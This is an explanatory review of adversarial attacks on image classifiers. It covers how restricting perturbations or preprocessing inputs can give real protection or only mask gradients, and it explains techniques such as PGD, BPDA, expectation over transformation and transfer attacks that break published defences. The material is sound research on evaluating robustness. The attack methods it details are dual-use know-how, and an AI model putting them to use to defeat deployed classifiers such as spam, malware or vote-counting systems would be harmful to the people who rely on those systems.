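# Adversarial robustness claimed from restricting perturbations: real protection and gradient masking

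## Adversarial examples, attacks and the claim at issue

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, which assigns a label to an image. Someone adds a pattern to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, and the label changes. Researchers have known since about 2013 that ordinary neural networks fail in this way.

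The failures matter to anyone who runs a spam filter or a malware detector, because other people profit from fooling it. They also matter when nobody is attacking, because random testing can miss rare faults that a deliberate search for the worst case may find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion.

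Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers have broken most of them. One family of defences restricts the input or the classifier. The system compresses the input, represents it as the weights of a small network, or uses a classifier whose own weights must obey some constraint. The hope is that these restrictions keep harmful changes to the input from affecting the classifier's output.

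### The attacker's problem

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, θ for the model's weights and δ for the change, or perturbation. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high score and large when it does not. Training pushes the loss down by adjusting θ. The attacker leaves θ alone and pushes the loss up by adjusting δ. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, the attacker's problem is

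max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where S is the perturbation set, meaning all the changes the attacker is allowed to make.

An attacker wants the model to output a wrong label. A high loss is only a proxy for this, but it is useful because the loss, unlike the label, provides a gradient to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x as a point z that the model scores highest for a different class, that lies within a distance ε of x, and that is itself a valid input (for an image, every pixel value is within the allowed range).

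The distance is nearly always one of three norms. An L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel. With grey levels from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets a pixel at level 100 end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every other pixel may move by as much. An L2 limit caps the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A limit of 36/255 lets the attacker move one pixel by 36 levels, four pixels by 18 levels each, or all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by about 1.3 levels each. An L0 limit caps the number of changed entries, regardless of the size of each change, which suits data made of zeros and ones. In a 15-by-15-by-15 grid of filled and empty cells, an L0 limit of 10 lets the attacker flip up to ten of the 3,375 cells.

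Limits in different norms cannot be compared directly. Changing all 784 pixels by 8 levels stays within the L∞ limit above but has an L2 length of 224 levels, about six times the L2 limit.

The perturbation set is one part of the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong label or one in particular. Carlini and colleagues follow an old rule of cryptography that a defence must hold up against someone who knows exactly how it works. An attacker with full access to the model and its weights is called a "white-box" attacker. Norm limits describe real attackers only crudely, because a malware author does not care how many bytes change so long as the program still runs. Carlini and colleagues still defend these limits, because a precise limit makes a claim of robustness falsifiable and because a model that fails under tiny norm-bounded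 changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

### How attacks search

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at x, or at a random allowed point near x. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss and how steeply. Under an L∞ limit it keeps only the direction and moves every pixel by a fixed step α. Then comes the projection: any pixel that has left its allowed range goes back to the edge of that range. The attack repeats this for a set number of steps, often from several random starts. In symbols, with Π for the projection,

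xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) )

Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the limit ε is 8 and the step is 3. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 103, then 106, then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But they had studied ordinary networks and networks trained on adversarial examples, where following the gradient does increase the loss. Their results don't automatically carry over to a system that compresses or refits its input before classifying it.

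Other attacks need no gradient from the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, which often works because separately trained models make many of the same mistakes. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used 800 queries to commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to train a substitute for each. Amazon's classifier then misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples computed on the substitutes, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

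In a query-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and uses only its outputs. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that help. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks like this one tend to fail against models with built-in randomness.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed suite, AutoAttack, so that the outcome would not depend on how well a defence's own designers had tuned their tests:

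- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that climbs the usual cross-entropy loss and halves its step size when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search to aim at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that stays the same if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant.
- Targeted FAB, also a gradient method, looks for the smallest change that crosses into each of nine wrong classes.
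- Square Attack, the only part that uses no gradients, gets one run of 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of the models. They still call AutoAttack a minimal test, not a final one.

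### Why a failed attack proves so little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Its true value depends on the worst δ in S for each input, which testers usually cannot compute except for small networks. Instead, they count the inputs that withstood the attacks they tried. A better attack might find adversarial examples for some of those inputs, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true value.

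A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in S changes the model's prediction for a given input. The share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, since the proof method may fail on inputs that are in fact safe. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile? (2023)* distinguishes accuracy that holds however the adversary perturbs the samples from accuracy against a fixed set of attacks.

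*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both numbers for a network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the network classifies 81.1% of unaltered test images correctly. With an L2 limit of 36/255, it has certificates for 69.9% and withstands AutoAttack on 76.1%. With a limit of 108/255, the figures are 40.4% and 62.6%, and the true robust accuracy lies somewhere in the 22-point gap between them.

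Most defences have no certificate, so the lower bound is zero and the robustness estimate depends entirely on the quality of the attack. A weak attack can be easy to miss. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in vote counting, one classifier kept 16% accuracy against an iterative gradient attack that could change every pixel by the full 255 levels. An attacker with that much freedom can replace the picture with one from another class, so the true accuracy must be zero and the remaining 16% is due entirely to the attack's failure.

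Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all claiming robustness against white-box attackers. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they broke six completely and one partially, within the limits the original papers had set.

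### The claim, and what "restriction" can mean

The main case concerns weight-space classifiers, which take the weights of another network as input and never receive the image's pixels. That network, called an implicit neural representation (INR), is small and fitted to one image or shape. Given a pixel's coordinates, it returns that pixel's value, so its weights encode the whole image.

Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Parameter-Space Classifiers*, built five attacks for such systems and tried them on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and three-dimensional shapes. They concluded that the classifiers are "inherently robust to adversarial attacks", with no special training, and gave two reasons. First, the attacker can change only the pixels, and the fitting step, which tries to reproduce the image without using the label, tends to blur an adversarial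 pattern before it reaches the classifier. Second, a white-box attacker has to send the gradient back through every step of the fitting, which takes a lot of computation.

If the fitting erases the pattern, fewer adversarial examples exist, but if it only makes the gradient hard to compute or useless, all of them may still be there. Shor and colleagues later narrowed their claim to gradient-based attacks, in a version retitled *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*. In 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues drove accuracy to nearly zero in *Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers* by replacing the fitting step with a learned imitation of it, but only part of that drop remained when they refitted the altered images with the real step.

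"Restriction" can mean three separate things, which is part of the difficulty. One is a threat model's limit on what the attacker may change. Lowering an L∞ limit from 8/255 to 4/255 shrinks the set of allowed perturbations, S, but doesn't change the model, so any gain in robust accuracy depends on the attacker keeping to the limit.

A system can instead restrict what part of a change reaches the classifier. S stays the same, but a processing step R comes first, so the classifier receives R(x + δ). Suppose R rounds grey levels to the nearest multiple of 32, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8. A pixel at 100 becomes 96, as does every value from 92 to 108, so the attacker cannot alter what the classifier receives from that pixel. A pixel at 110 also becomes 96, but raising it by 8 gives 118, which rounds to 128, so the classifier receives a change of 32. Rounding blocks some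 of the attacker's changes and magnifies others, and which effect matters more depends on the classifier. Weight-space classifiers work the same way, with fitting as R.

Finally, a designer can restrict which weights the model may have. The certified network above uses orthogonal weight matrices. If W is orthogonal, Wδ is as long as δ, so a stack of these layers cannot amplify a perturbation. Such constraints can support a proof of robustness, which rounding and refitting do not provide by themselves.

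Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a model's gradients do not lead to them. PGD then fails and the measured robust accuracy stays high, although the adversarial examples remain in S, where another method could find them. Rounding, for instance, can cause gradient masking because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and colleagues write that the failure of a gradient-based attack "does not mean that the space of adversarial perturbations decreased".

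Any restriction raises the question of whether it removed the adversarial examples or only made them hard to find. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), an early paper on gradient masking, reports what seem to be examples of both. When the defence made a model robust only to small changes, with ε at 0.15, the model still misclassified up to 71.25% of the adversarial examples computed on a substitute model. With ε at 0.3, the same transfer attack stopped working. The stronger defence may have removed the examples, but one failed transfer attack is not enough to show that it did.

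## How much protection a smaller perturbation space gives

An attacker who can change only a tenth of an image's pixels is weaker than one who can change them all. How much weaker depends on the norm that limits the perturbation and, even more, on which pixels the attacker can change. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the difference, and experiments on neural networks have produced similar results.

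The calculation also applies to restrictions other than limiting which pixels the attacker can change. Let X be the input space and V the subspace of perturbations that the attacker can build by scaling and adding a fixed list of patterns. The dimension of V, dim V, is the smallest number of patterns needed to build every perturbation in V. For images of 1,000 pixels, dim X = 1,000. If the attacker can change only 100 of the pixels, each pattern is a single pixel and dim V = 100, but a pattern can also be a stripe or a smooth wave across the whole image.

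### The law for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The sign of the score determines the label. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker succeeds if this change moves the score across zero. Here, the attacker's reach means the largest change in the score that the attacker can cause.

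Suppose every weight has the same size c, though the signs may differ. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the best attack moves each of the d available pixels by ε in the harmful direction. Each pixel contributes εc, so the reach is εcd. Under an L2 limit of ε, the best attack spreads its budget evenly, moving each pixel by ε/√d. Each pixel then contributes εc/√d, so the reach is εc√d.

With 1,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and c = 0.01, an L∞ limit of 0.03 gives the attacker a reach of 0.3. Restricting the attacker to 100 pixels cuts that to 0.03, or 10% of the original reach. Under an L2 limit of 1, the same restriction cuts the reach from 0.316 to 0.1, or about 32% of the original. For an image with a score of 0.05, the restriction stops the L∞ attacker but not the L2 attacker.

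For a general norm Lp, the share of the reach that the attacker keeps is

(dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

so q is 1 for L∞ and 2 for L2. An L1 limit caps the sum of all the pixel changes. There 1/q is zero and the attacker loses nothing, because the best L1 attack puts its whole budget into one pixel, and when all the weights have the same size any pixel will do.

Real weights differ in size, but Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues show in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) that the law still holds on average if the subspace is chosen at random. For any set of weights, the reach is ε times the q-norm of the available weights, (Σ|wᵢ|^q)^(1/q). A random set of d pixels out of n contains, on average, d/n of the full sum, and taking the root scales the reach by (d/n)^(1/q). For L2 this last step is an approximation, which is good unless d is small.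 The argument fails for L1 because the reach then depends on the single largest available weight, and an average gives little information about a maximum.

### The law in trained networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the law on three image classifiers: a small network for MNIST (handwritten digits), a larger one for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet50 for ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 input values each and fall into 1,000 classes. For each image, they drew a new random set of input values, ran 16 steps of PGD on those values alone and recorded whether the network misclassified the result. They repeated this over a grid of limits and dimensions.

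Attack success followed a different curve against ε for each subspace dimension, and attacks in smaller subspaces needed a larger ε to succeed as often. When the researchers multiplied ε by dim V/dim X for L∞, or by its square root for L2, the curves nearly coincided. The fit was worse for L1, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the measured L1 success fell at the largest values of ε. Raising ε cannot make the attacker's best perturbation worse, so the fall suggests that the search was failing, and the researchers also suspected their optimiser.

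With some standard step sizes, PGD never used its full budget, so the effective limit was well below the stated one. This would have looked like protection, so for L2 they set each step to half of ε.

If the law holds, confining an attacker to a random subspace protects a model only as much as lowering ε would. An attacker who can change 10% of the coordinates under an L∞ limit of 8/255 does about as well as one who can change all of them under a limit of 0.8/255, which can still be enough for the attack to succeed. Godfrey and colleagues found that attack success dropped significantly only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions. The 10% figure is specific to their models and perturbation limits, and the law itself has no threshold.

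Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard studied the L2 case earlier, in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), asking how long the smallest successful perturbation in a random subspace has to be. If the reach shrinks by a factor of √(dim V/dim X), the perturbation must be √(dim X/dim V) times as long to compensate. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation ten times as long, which may still be too faint to see.

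The reason is that an arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction in n dimensions has a length of about √(d/n) within any d of them. The squares of its n coordinates sum to 1, so any d of those squares sum to about d/n. If the classifier's decision boundaries are curved, the proof also requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat over the distances involved, and this condition gets stricter as the subspace shrinks. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, with 1,000 images each. The smallest perturbations they found averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length, even when restricted to a hundredth of the dimensions.

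The factor is √(dim X) for a single random direction, or nearly 400 for an ImageNet photograph. This is why a network can fail under a tiny adversarial change but still work under random noise of the same size.

Deep networks follow the same law as linear classifiers because, over a short enough distance, a differentiable network behaves like a linear classifier with the gradient as its weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) applies this to the loss. To a first approximation, an Lp attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the q-norm of the loss gradient. Networks usually start with random weights whose variance is 1/n for n inputs, so a typical weight has a size of about 1/√n. An L∞ attack adds up n such weights, so its effect grows as √n. (The same growth appears under L2 if the limit rises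 with the size of the image, so that the change per pixel stays the same.) The paper proves this for a wide class of networks before training. In its experiments, the trend persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but penalising large gradients weakened it and eventually removed it.

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that an attacker confined to d dimensions is effectively equivalent to an unconfined attacker facing a d-dimensional input. That holds only if the weights stay the same size. Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs and an L∞ attacker can change only 100 of them, chosen at random. The attacker's reach falls to 1% of its original value. If a new network with 100 inputs replaces the original, its initial weights are ten times larger, so the reach falls only to 10%. A designer who compresses the input and trains a new classifier on the result may get only this smaller benefit.

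### Why random subspaces are the favourable case

The subspaces so far were chosen at random, which favors the defender. For the earlier classifier with 1,000 weights of equal size, V could instead be spanned by a single pattern, with +1 at every pixel with a positive weight and −1 at every pixel with a negative one. This V has only one dimension, but it contains the best attack under both L∞ and L2, so the attacker keeps the entire reach. If V instead contains every perturbation orthogonal to that pattern, it has 999 dimensions but the attacker's reach is zero.

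Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, generalize this for L2 attacks on two-class models. Their measure, α, is the share of the gradient's length that lies inside the subspace V. For a random subspace, α is about √(dim V/dim X), which matches the earlier scaling law. For a subspace that contains the gradient, α is 1. They call a subspace "adversarially viable" if α stays above some threshold for most inputs. Under certain smoothness conditions, they prove a lower bound on the share of inputs that an attacker can flip using such a subspace. The bound depends on α and on each input's margin, which is the model's output divided by the length of its gradient and roughly measures the distance to the decision boundary.

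They also show that if the output is a convex function of the input and α never exceeds a bound c, the attacker can flip only inputs whose margin is at most cε. A small α therefore guarantees protection under these conditions, but neural networks are rarely convex.

In a neural network the gradient changes from image to image, so no single pattern is best for every image, but the gradients have a lot in common. Dohmatob and colleagues computed gradients at 1,000 inputs, extracted their dominant direction (the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix) and added that one pattern to a separate set of test inputs. The share of inputs that changed label rose rapidly with ε, both on simulated data and for a network that tells handwritten 0s from 8s.

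An attacker can choose a good subspace without the model's gradients. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restricted attacks to slowly varying patterns, on the theory that image classifiers rely on them most. They tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on an ImageNet classifier. This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. With 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions, or one in 64, it succeeded on every image, and the mean squared change per pixel was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack. The law predicts a 64-fold increase for a random subspace of that size. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of the images with 588 dimensions and on 56% with 147, about a thousandth of the total.

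In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the directions, all at right angles to one another, that each cause an error on a single image. If each direction must capture a share α of the gradient's length, there can be at most 1/α² of them, because the squares of the shares cannot sum to more than 1. For example, a share of one fifth allows at most 25 directions.

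A simple network on MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, had an average of 44 such directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, averaged 15 directions, of which 2 also fooled a second network. The perturbations were large, with an L2 length of 5 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 46 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. The counts would be lower at stricter limits, but a restriction that blocks only one or two of these directions still leaves the attacker with the others.

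### How a smaller space can help the attacker

A subspace never contains a better perturbation than the whole space does, but it can be much easier to search. This matters most to an attacker who sees only the model's output label. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, start from a noisy copy of the image that lies on the decision boundary. They add many small random vectors to it, one at a time, and query the model after each. They keep a vector's sign if the model misclassifies the result and flip it if the model returns the original label. When they average these signed vectors, the components along the boundary tend to cancel, which leaves the direction straight across it. A few hundred vectors are very few for 150,000 dimensions, so the average is still noisy. In a smaller subspace, the same number of vectors gives a more accurate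 direction.

Guo and colleagues used low-frequency patterns to cut the median number of queries for one label-only attack to about 1,000 per image, a quarter of what it had needed before. They also halved the queries for an attack that estimates gradients from queries, and fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service with 1,000 queries.

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that learns which perturbations to try. The attacker first computes a public model's gradients on up to 9,000 images, which need not resemble the target's training data. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each gradient into a short code and reconstructs it. An existing query attack then draws random codes and decodes them, instead of drawing random pixel noise. On a classifier of bird species, this reduced the median L2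 length of the perturbations from 2.64 to 0.82. The ordinary attack took about 10,000 queries to lower accuracy to 66%, and the new one took fewer than 1,000.

The gain depends on which directions are used, not just how many. When the attacker replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard linear compression method, and kept 9,024 components, the attack did about as well as an unrestricted one. Gains were also smaller on other targets: from 1.63 to 1.07 on one ImageNet model, and from 2.94 to 2.51 on a classifier of car models.

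Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations are low-rank by nature, but their argument does not show that one small, fixed subspace contains them all. They note correctly that at each step of a gradient attack, the gradient is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so in a model with 1,000 classes it lies in a subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions. But that subspace changes as the image changes, and an L∞ attack that keeps only the signs of the gradient moves outside it.

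Their other evidence uses "rank" in a different sense. They treated each perturbation as a grid of numbers, kept the largest 20% of its singular values (roughly, its strongest row-and-column patterns), and found that the median L2 length of successful attacks rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. This measures how simple the perturbation is as a picture, not how many dimensions an attacker needs.

Confining an attacker to a smaller set of perturbations cannot lower a model's true robust accuracy. Yet the bird classifier's measured robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 2 fell from 66% under the ordinary attack to about 20% under the confined one, because the ordinary attack had missed many adversarial examples.

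### What happens when the image itself grows

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and let the attacker change every pixel. They trained 192 networks on three collections: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures made by ten image generators. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel that PGD needed to succeed on 90% of the images.

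The required change was smaller for larger images. For the most robust network at each size, it fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for generated images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' √n argument would also predict a fall, by a factor of up to 39 if nothing else changed, which is how much the number of pixels grew.

But whether networks for larger images are easier to attack depends on how the perturbation is measured. The number of pixels grew faster than the change per pixel shrank, so the L2 length of the perturbation rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food. Under a fixed L2 limit, the network for the larger food images would have looked more robust.

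Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues dispute another explanation of why dimension matters. Several theorists have argued that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies close to the boundary of any region that fills up to half of it. The argument holds only if each class of images is spread fairly evenly over the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel's team tested this by drawing the tightest box they could around each class, and found that the box's share of the cube's volume shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. When classes are that concentrated, the theorists' lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example falls below zero, so it doesn't rule out robust classifiers. The trained networks still became more fragile per pixel as the images grew, and it remains unclear whether the cause is geometry, the data or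 the design of the networks.

The study doesn't test the scaling law for subspaces, since no attacker in it was confined to one. Its results are consistent with the view of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that adversarial vulnerability could come from the trained network, not just from the space around the image.

### Measuring reach instead of counting dimensions

How much a restriction protects a model depends on how far the allowed changes can move the model's output, compared with how far the output must move before the label changes. The number of dimensions is enough to judge this only when the dimensions were chosen at random.

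The same test applies when a system compresses its input. Suppose a linear step A turns 784 pixels into 50 numbers, and a linear classifier with weights v scores those numbers. The score is v·(Ax), which equals (Aᵀv)·x, so the attacker faces a linear classifier on the 784 pixels with weights Aᵀv. The reach is ε times the q-norm of Aᵀv, and neither 784 nor 50 appears in that formula. If Aᵀv equals the weights of a classifier that reads the pixels directly, compressing the image gives no protection.

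## How a restriction can hide the gradient and leave the attack in place

PGD follows the gradient, which describes only how the output responds to vanishingly small changes in the input. It doesn't measure what an attacker can achieve, which can stay the same even when a restriction changes the gradient.

In a 2018 survey of nine defences, Athalye and colleagues broke seven. All seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by how a defence is built. The other two used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. Gradient attacks worked normally on both, and Athalye's team could not push accuracy below what the designers had reported. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), and the other kept 15% at half that limit.

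### Steps with no gradient

Suppose a system rounds each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Every value between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5, so changes within that range don't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except where the rounded value jumps, and there it is undefined. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image never changes. Starting from a random point doesn't help, because the gradient is zero there too.

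Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.03 and the pixel values are spread uniformly over the cells. Pushing a pixel from 0.51 to 0.54 leaves its rounded value at 0.5, but pushing one from 0.53 to 0.56 changes it from 0.5 to 0.6. Any pixel in the top 0.03 of its cell can cross into the next, which is 30% of them. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 0.1, so the average change is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, the same as without rounding. For any cell width w larger than the limit ε, a share ε/w of the pixels can cross and each rounded value changes by w, so the average change is always ε.

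Rounding removes the gradient from the earlier linear classifier but does not change how far an attacker can move the score on average. Without rounding, the classifier had 1,000 weights of size 0.01, so an L∞ limit of 0.03 let the attacker change the score by up to 0.3. With rounding, the attacker can move about 300 pixels by 0.1 each, and each changes the score by 0.001, for the same total of 0.3. The number of pixels close enough to a rounding edge varies between images, typically by about 15.

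Under an L2 limit, rounding even helps the attacker, who can change only the pixels that are already near an edge. Before rounding was added, an attacker with an L2 limit of 1 had a reach of 0.316 against the same classifier. After rounding, the same attacker can push roughly the 669 pixels nearest an edge over it, for a reach of about 0.67.

Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) to solve this problem. The attack runs the real rounding step forwards, but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function. Rounding returns roughly the value it receives, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose slope is 1. In the example, the gradient then equals the classifier's weights, and the attack moves every pixel in the harmful direction. With steps of 0.01, 10% of the pixels have crossed an edge after one step, 20% after two and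 30% after three. The attack ends at the best perturbation available, even though the substitute's slope is wrong at almost every pixel.

BPDA must use the real step in the forward pass and the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye's team used the substitute in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or stopped working.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that BPDA broke, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The designers' own attack on these discrete codes left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while BPDA left 0%. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had appeared to raise robust accuracy to 80%, but BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved by itself. The combined model had trained against the designers' weaker attack and so had not learned to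 resist a stronger one.

A substitute can also be a trained network, which is useful when the real step is too complicated to imitate by hand. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. The Hyperprior compressor held up well against attacks that used its true gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed under BPDA with a trained substitute. For another compressor, which produces more realistic images, attacks using the true gradients were usually the strongest or close to it. A differentiable step can therefore have gradients that are useless to an attacker, but a substitute doesn't always improve on them.

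### When rounding does protect

The calculation above assumed that pixel values are spread evenly over the cells. An attacker with a limit of 0.03 can't change the rounded value of a pixel between 0.48 and 0.52, because the pixel is too far from either edge of its cell. If every pixel were this close to the middle of its cell, the attacker's reach would be zero for any attack. If the pixels clustered near the edges instead, rounding would increase the average reach.

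Handwritten digits come close to the favourable case, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reduced these images to two levels. In the median image, the attacker could push only 47 of the 784 pixels from one level to the other. At an L∞ limit of 0.3, rounding raised an ordinary classifier's robust accuracy from 0% to 75%, even under BPDA. The attack's substitute for rounding was a weighted average of the two levels that leans towards the nearer one, so it approximates rounding more closely than the identity does.

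Because so few pixels could change, Chen and colleagues could sometimes prove that an image was safe. They listed the levels each pixel could reach and ran the classifier on every combination. If it gave the correct label each time, no attack within the limit could succeed. At a limit of 0.1, this certified 96.4% of 10,000 test images. At 0.3, the share fell to 4.3%, mostly because there were too many combinations to check, so this figure is a poor measure of the classifier's robustness at that limit.

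Rounding protects much less on colour photographs, because their pixel values don't form separate clusters. Under attack with a perturbation limit of 2/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 4.2% accuracy without rounding and 4.5% with 32 levels per colour channel. Using only two levels raised this to 18% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 38%. Retraining on two-level images raised accuracy to 80% on unaltered images and 46% under attack. Choosing the levels to fit the data did not remove the trade-off, because widely spaced levels discard details that the classifier needs, and closely spaced levels leave many pixels near a rounding boundary.

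### Gradients that change with every random draw

Some defences randomly transform the input before classifying it, or randomly switch off parts of the network. The attack then receives a gradient for one random draw, but the defence makes a new draw when it classifies the perturbed input, so a perturbation that works for the first draw may fail on the next.

The repair, expectation over transformation (EOT), maximises the average loss over the draws. If t is a random transformation and f is the loss after it, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

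∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x))

At each step, the attacker makes k draws, computes a gradient for each and averages them. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, so the sign is correct about 98% of the time.

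One defence in Athalye's survey resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded it with zeros at random positions. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled patterns from the whole range and reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. They defeated another defence, which randomly drops neurons, by averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step. They also had to fix a numerical fault in its backward pass, which divided by numbers close to zero.

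Randomness often occurs alongside other causes of masking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that reads noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It collects class scores from several layers of the network and combines them with a procedure called CrossMax, which subtracts the largest scores and then takes the third-highest remaining value for each class. The classifier kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

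Zhang and colleagues found that CrossMax itself was masking the gradient. A long run of ordinary PGD left accuracy at 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on the altered model and transferred them to the real one, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. All of these techniques were several years old. The figures come from 100 test images and vary by two or three points between runs, which is small compared with the total drop.

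### Gradients that pass through a long loop

A defence may run an optimisation loop on its input, for example to find a similar but cleaner image. The fitting step of a weight-space classifier is also such a loop. An attack computes the gradient through a loop by multiplying the derivatives of all the loop's steps. Over 100 steps, the gradient shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.9, and grows nearly 14,000-fold if each step multiplies it by 1.1.

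Under an L∞ limit, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone doesn't stop it. PGD becomes unreliable when the gradient's values are too small for the computer to represent, or when numerical errors outweigh them. A loop can also act like rounding if it pulls every input towards the nearest of several clean images. Small changes to the input then have almost no effect on the result until one changes which clean image is nearest.

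PixelDefend, another defence in the 2018 survey, searches near the input for an image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought that attacking the entire process was impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues also used BPDA here, bypassing the search in the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 9%.

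Reparameterisation can be used when the attacker can describe the loop's possible outputs directly. If g is the loop, the attacker chooses a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z instead of over pixels. Because the loop doesn't change h(z), the gradient only has to pass through h and the classifier.

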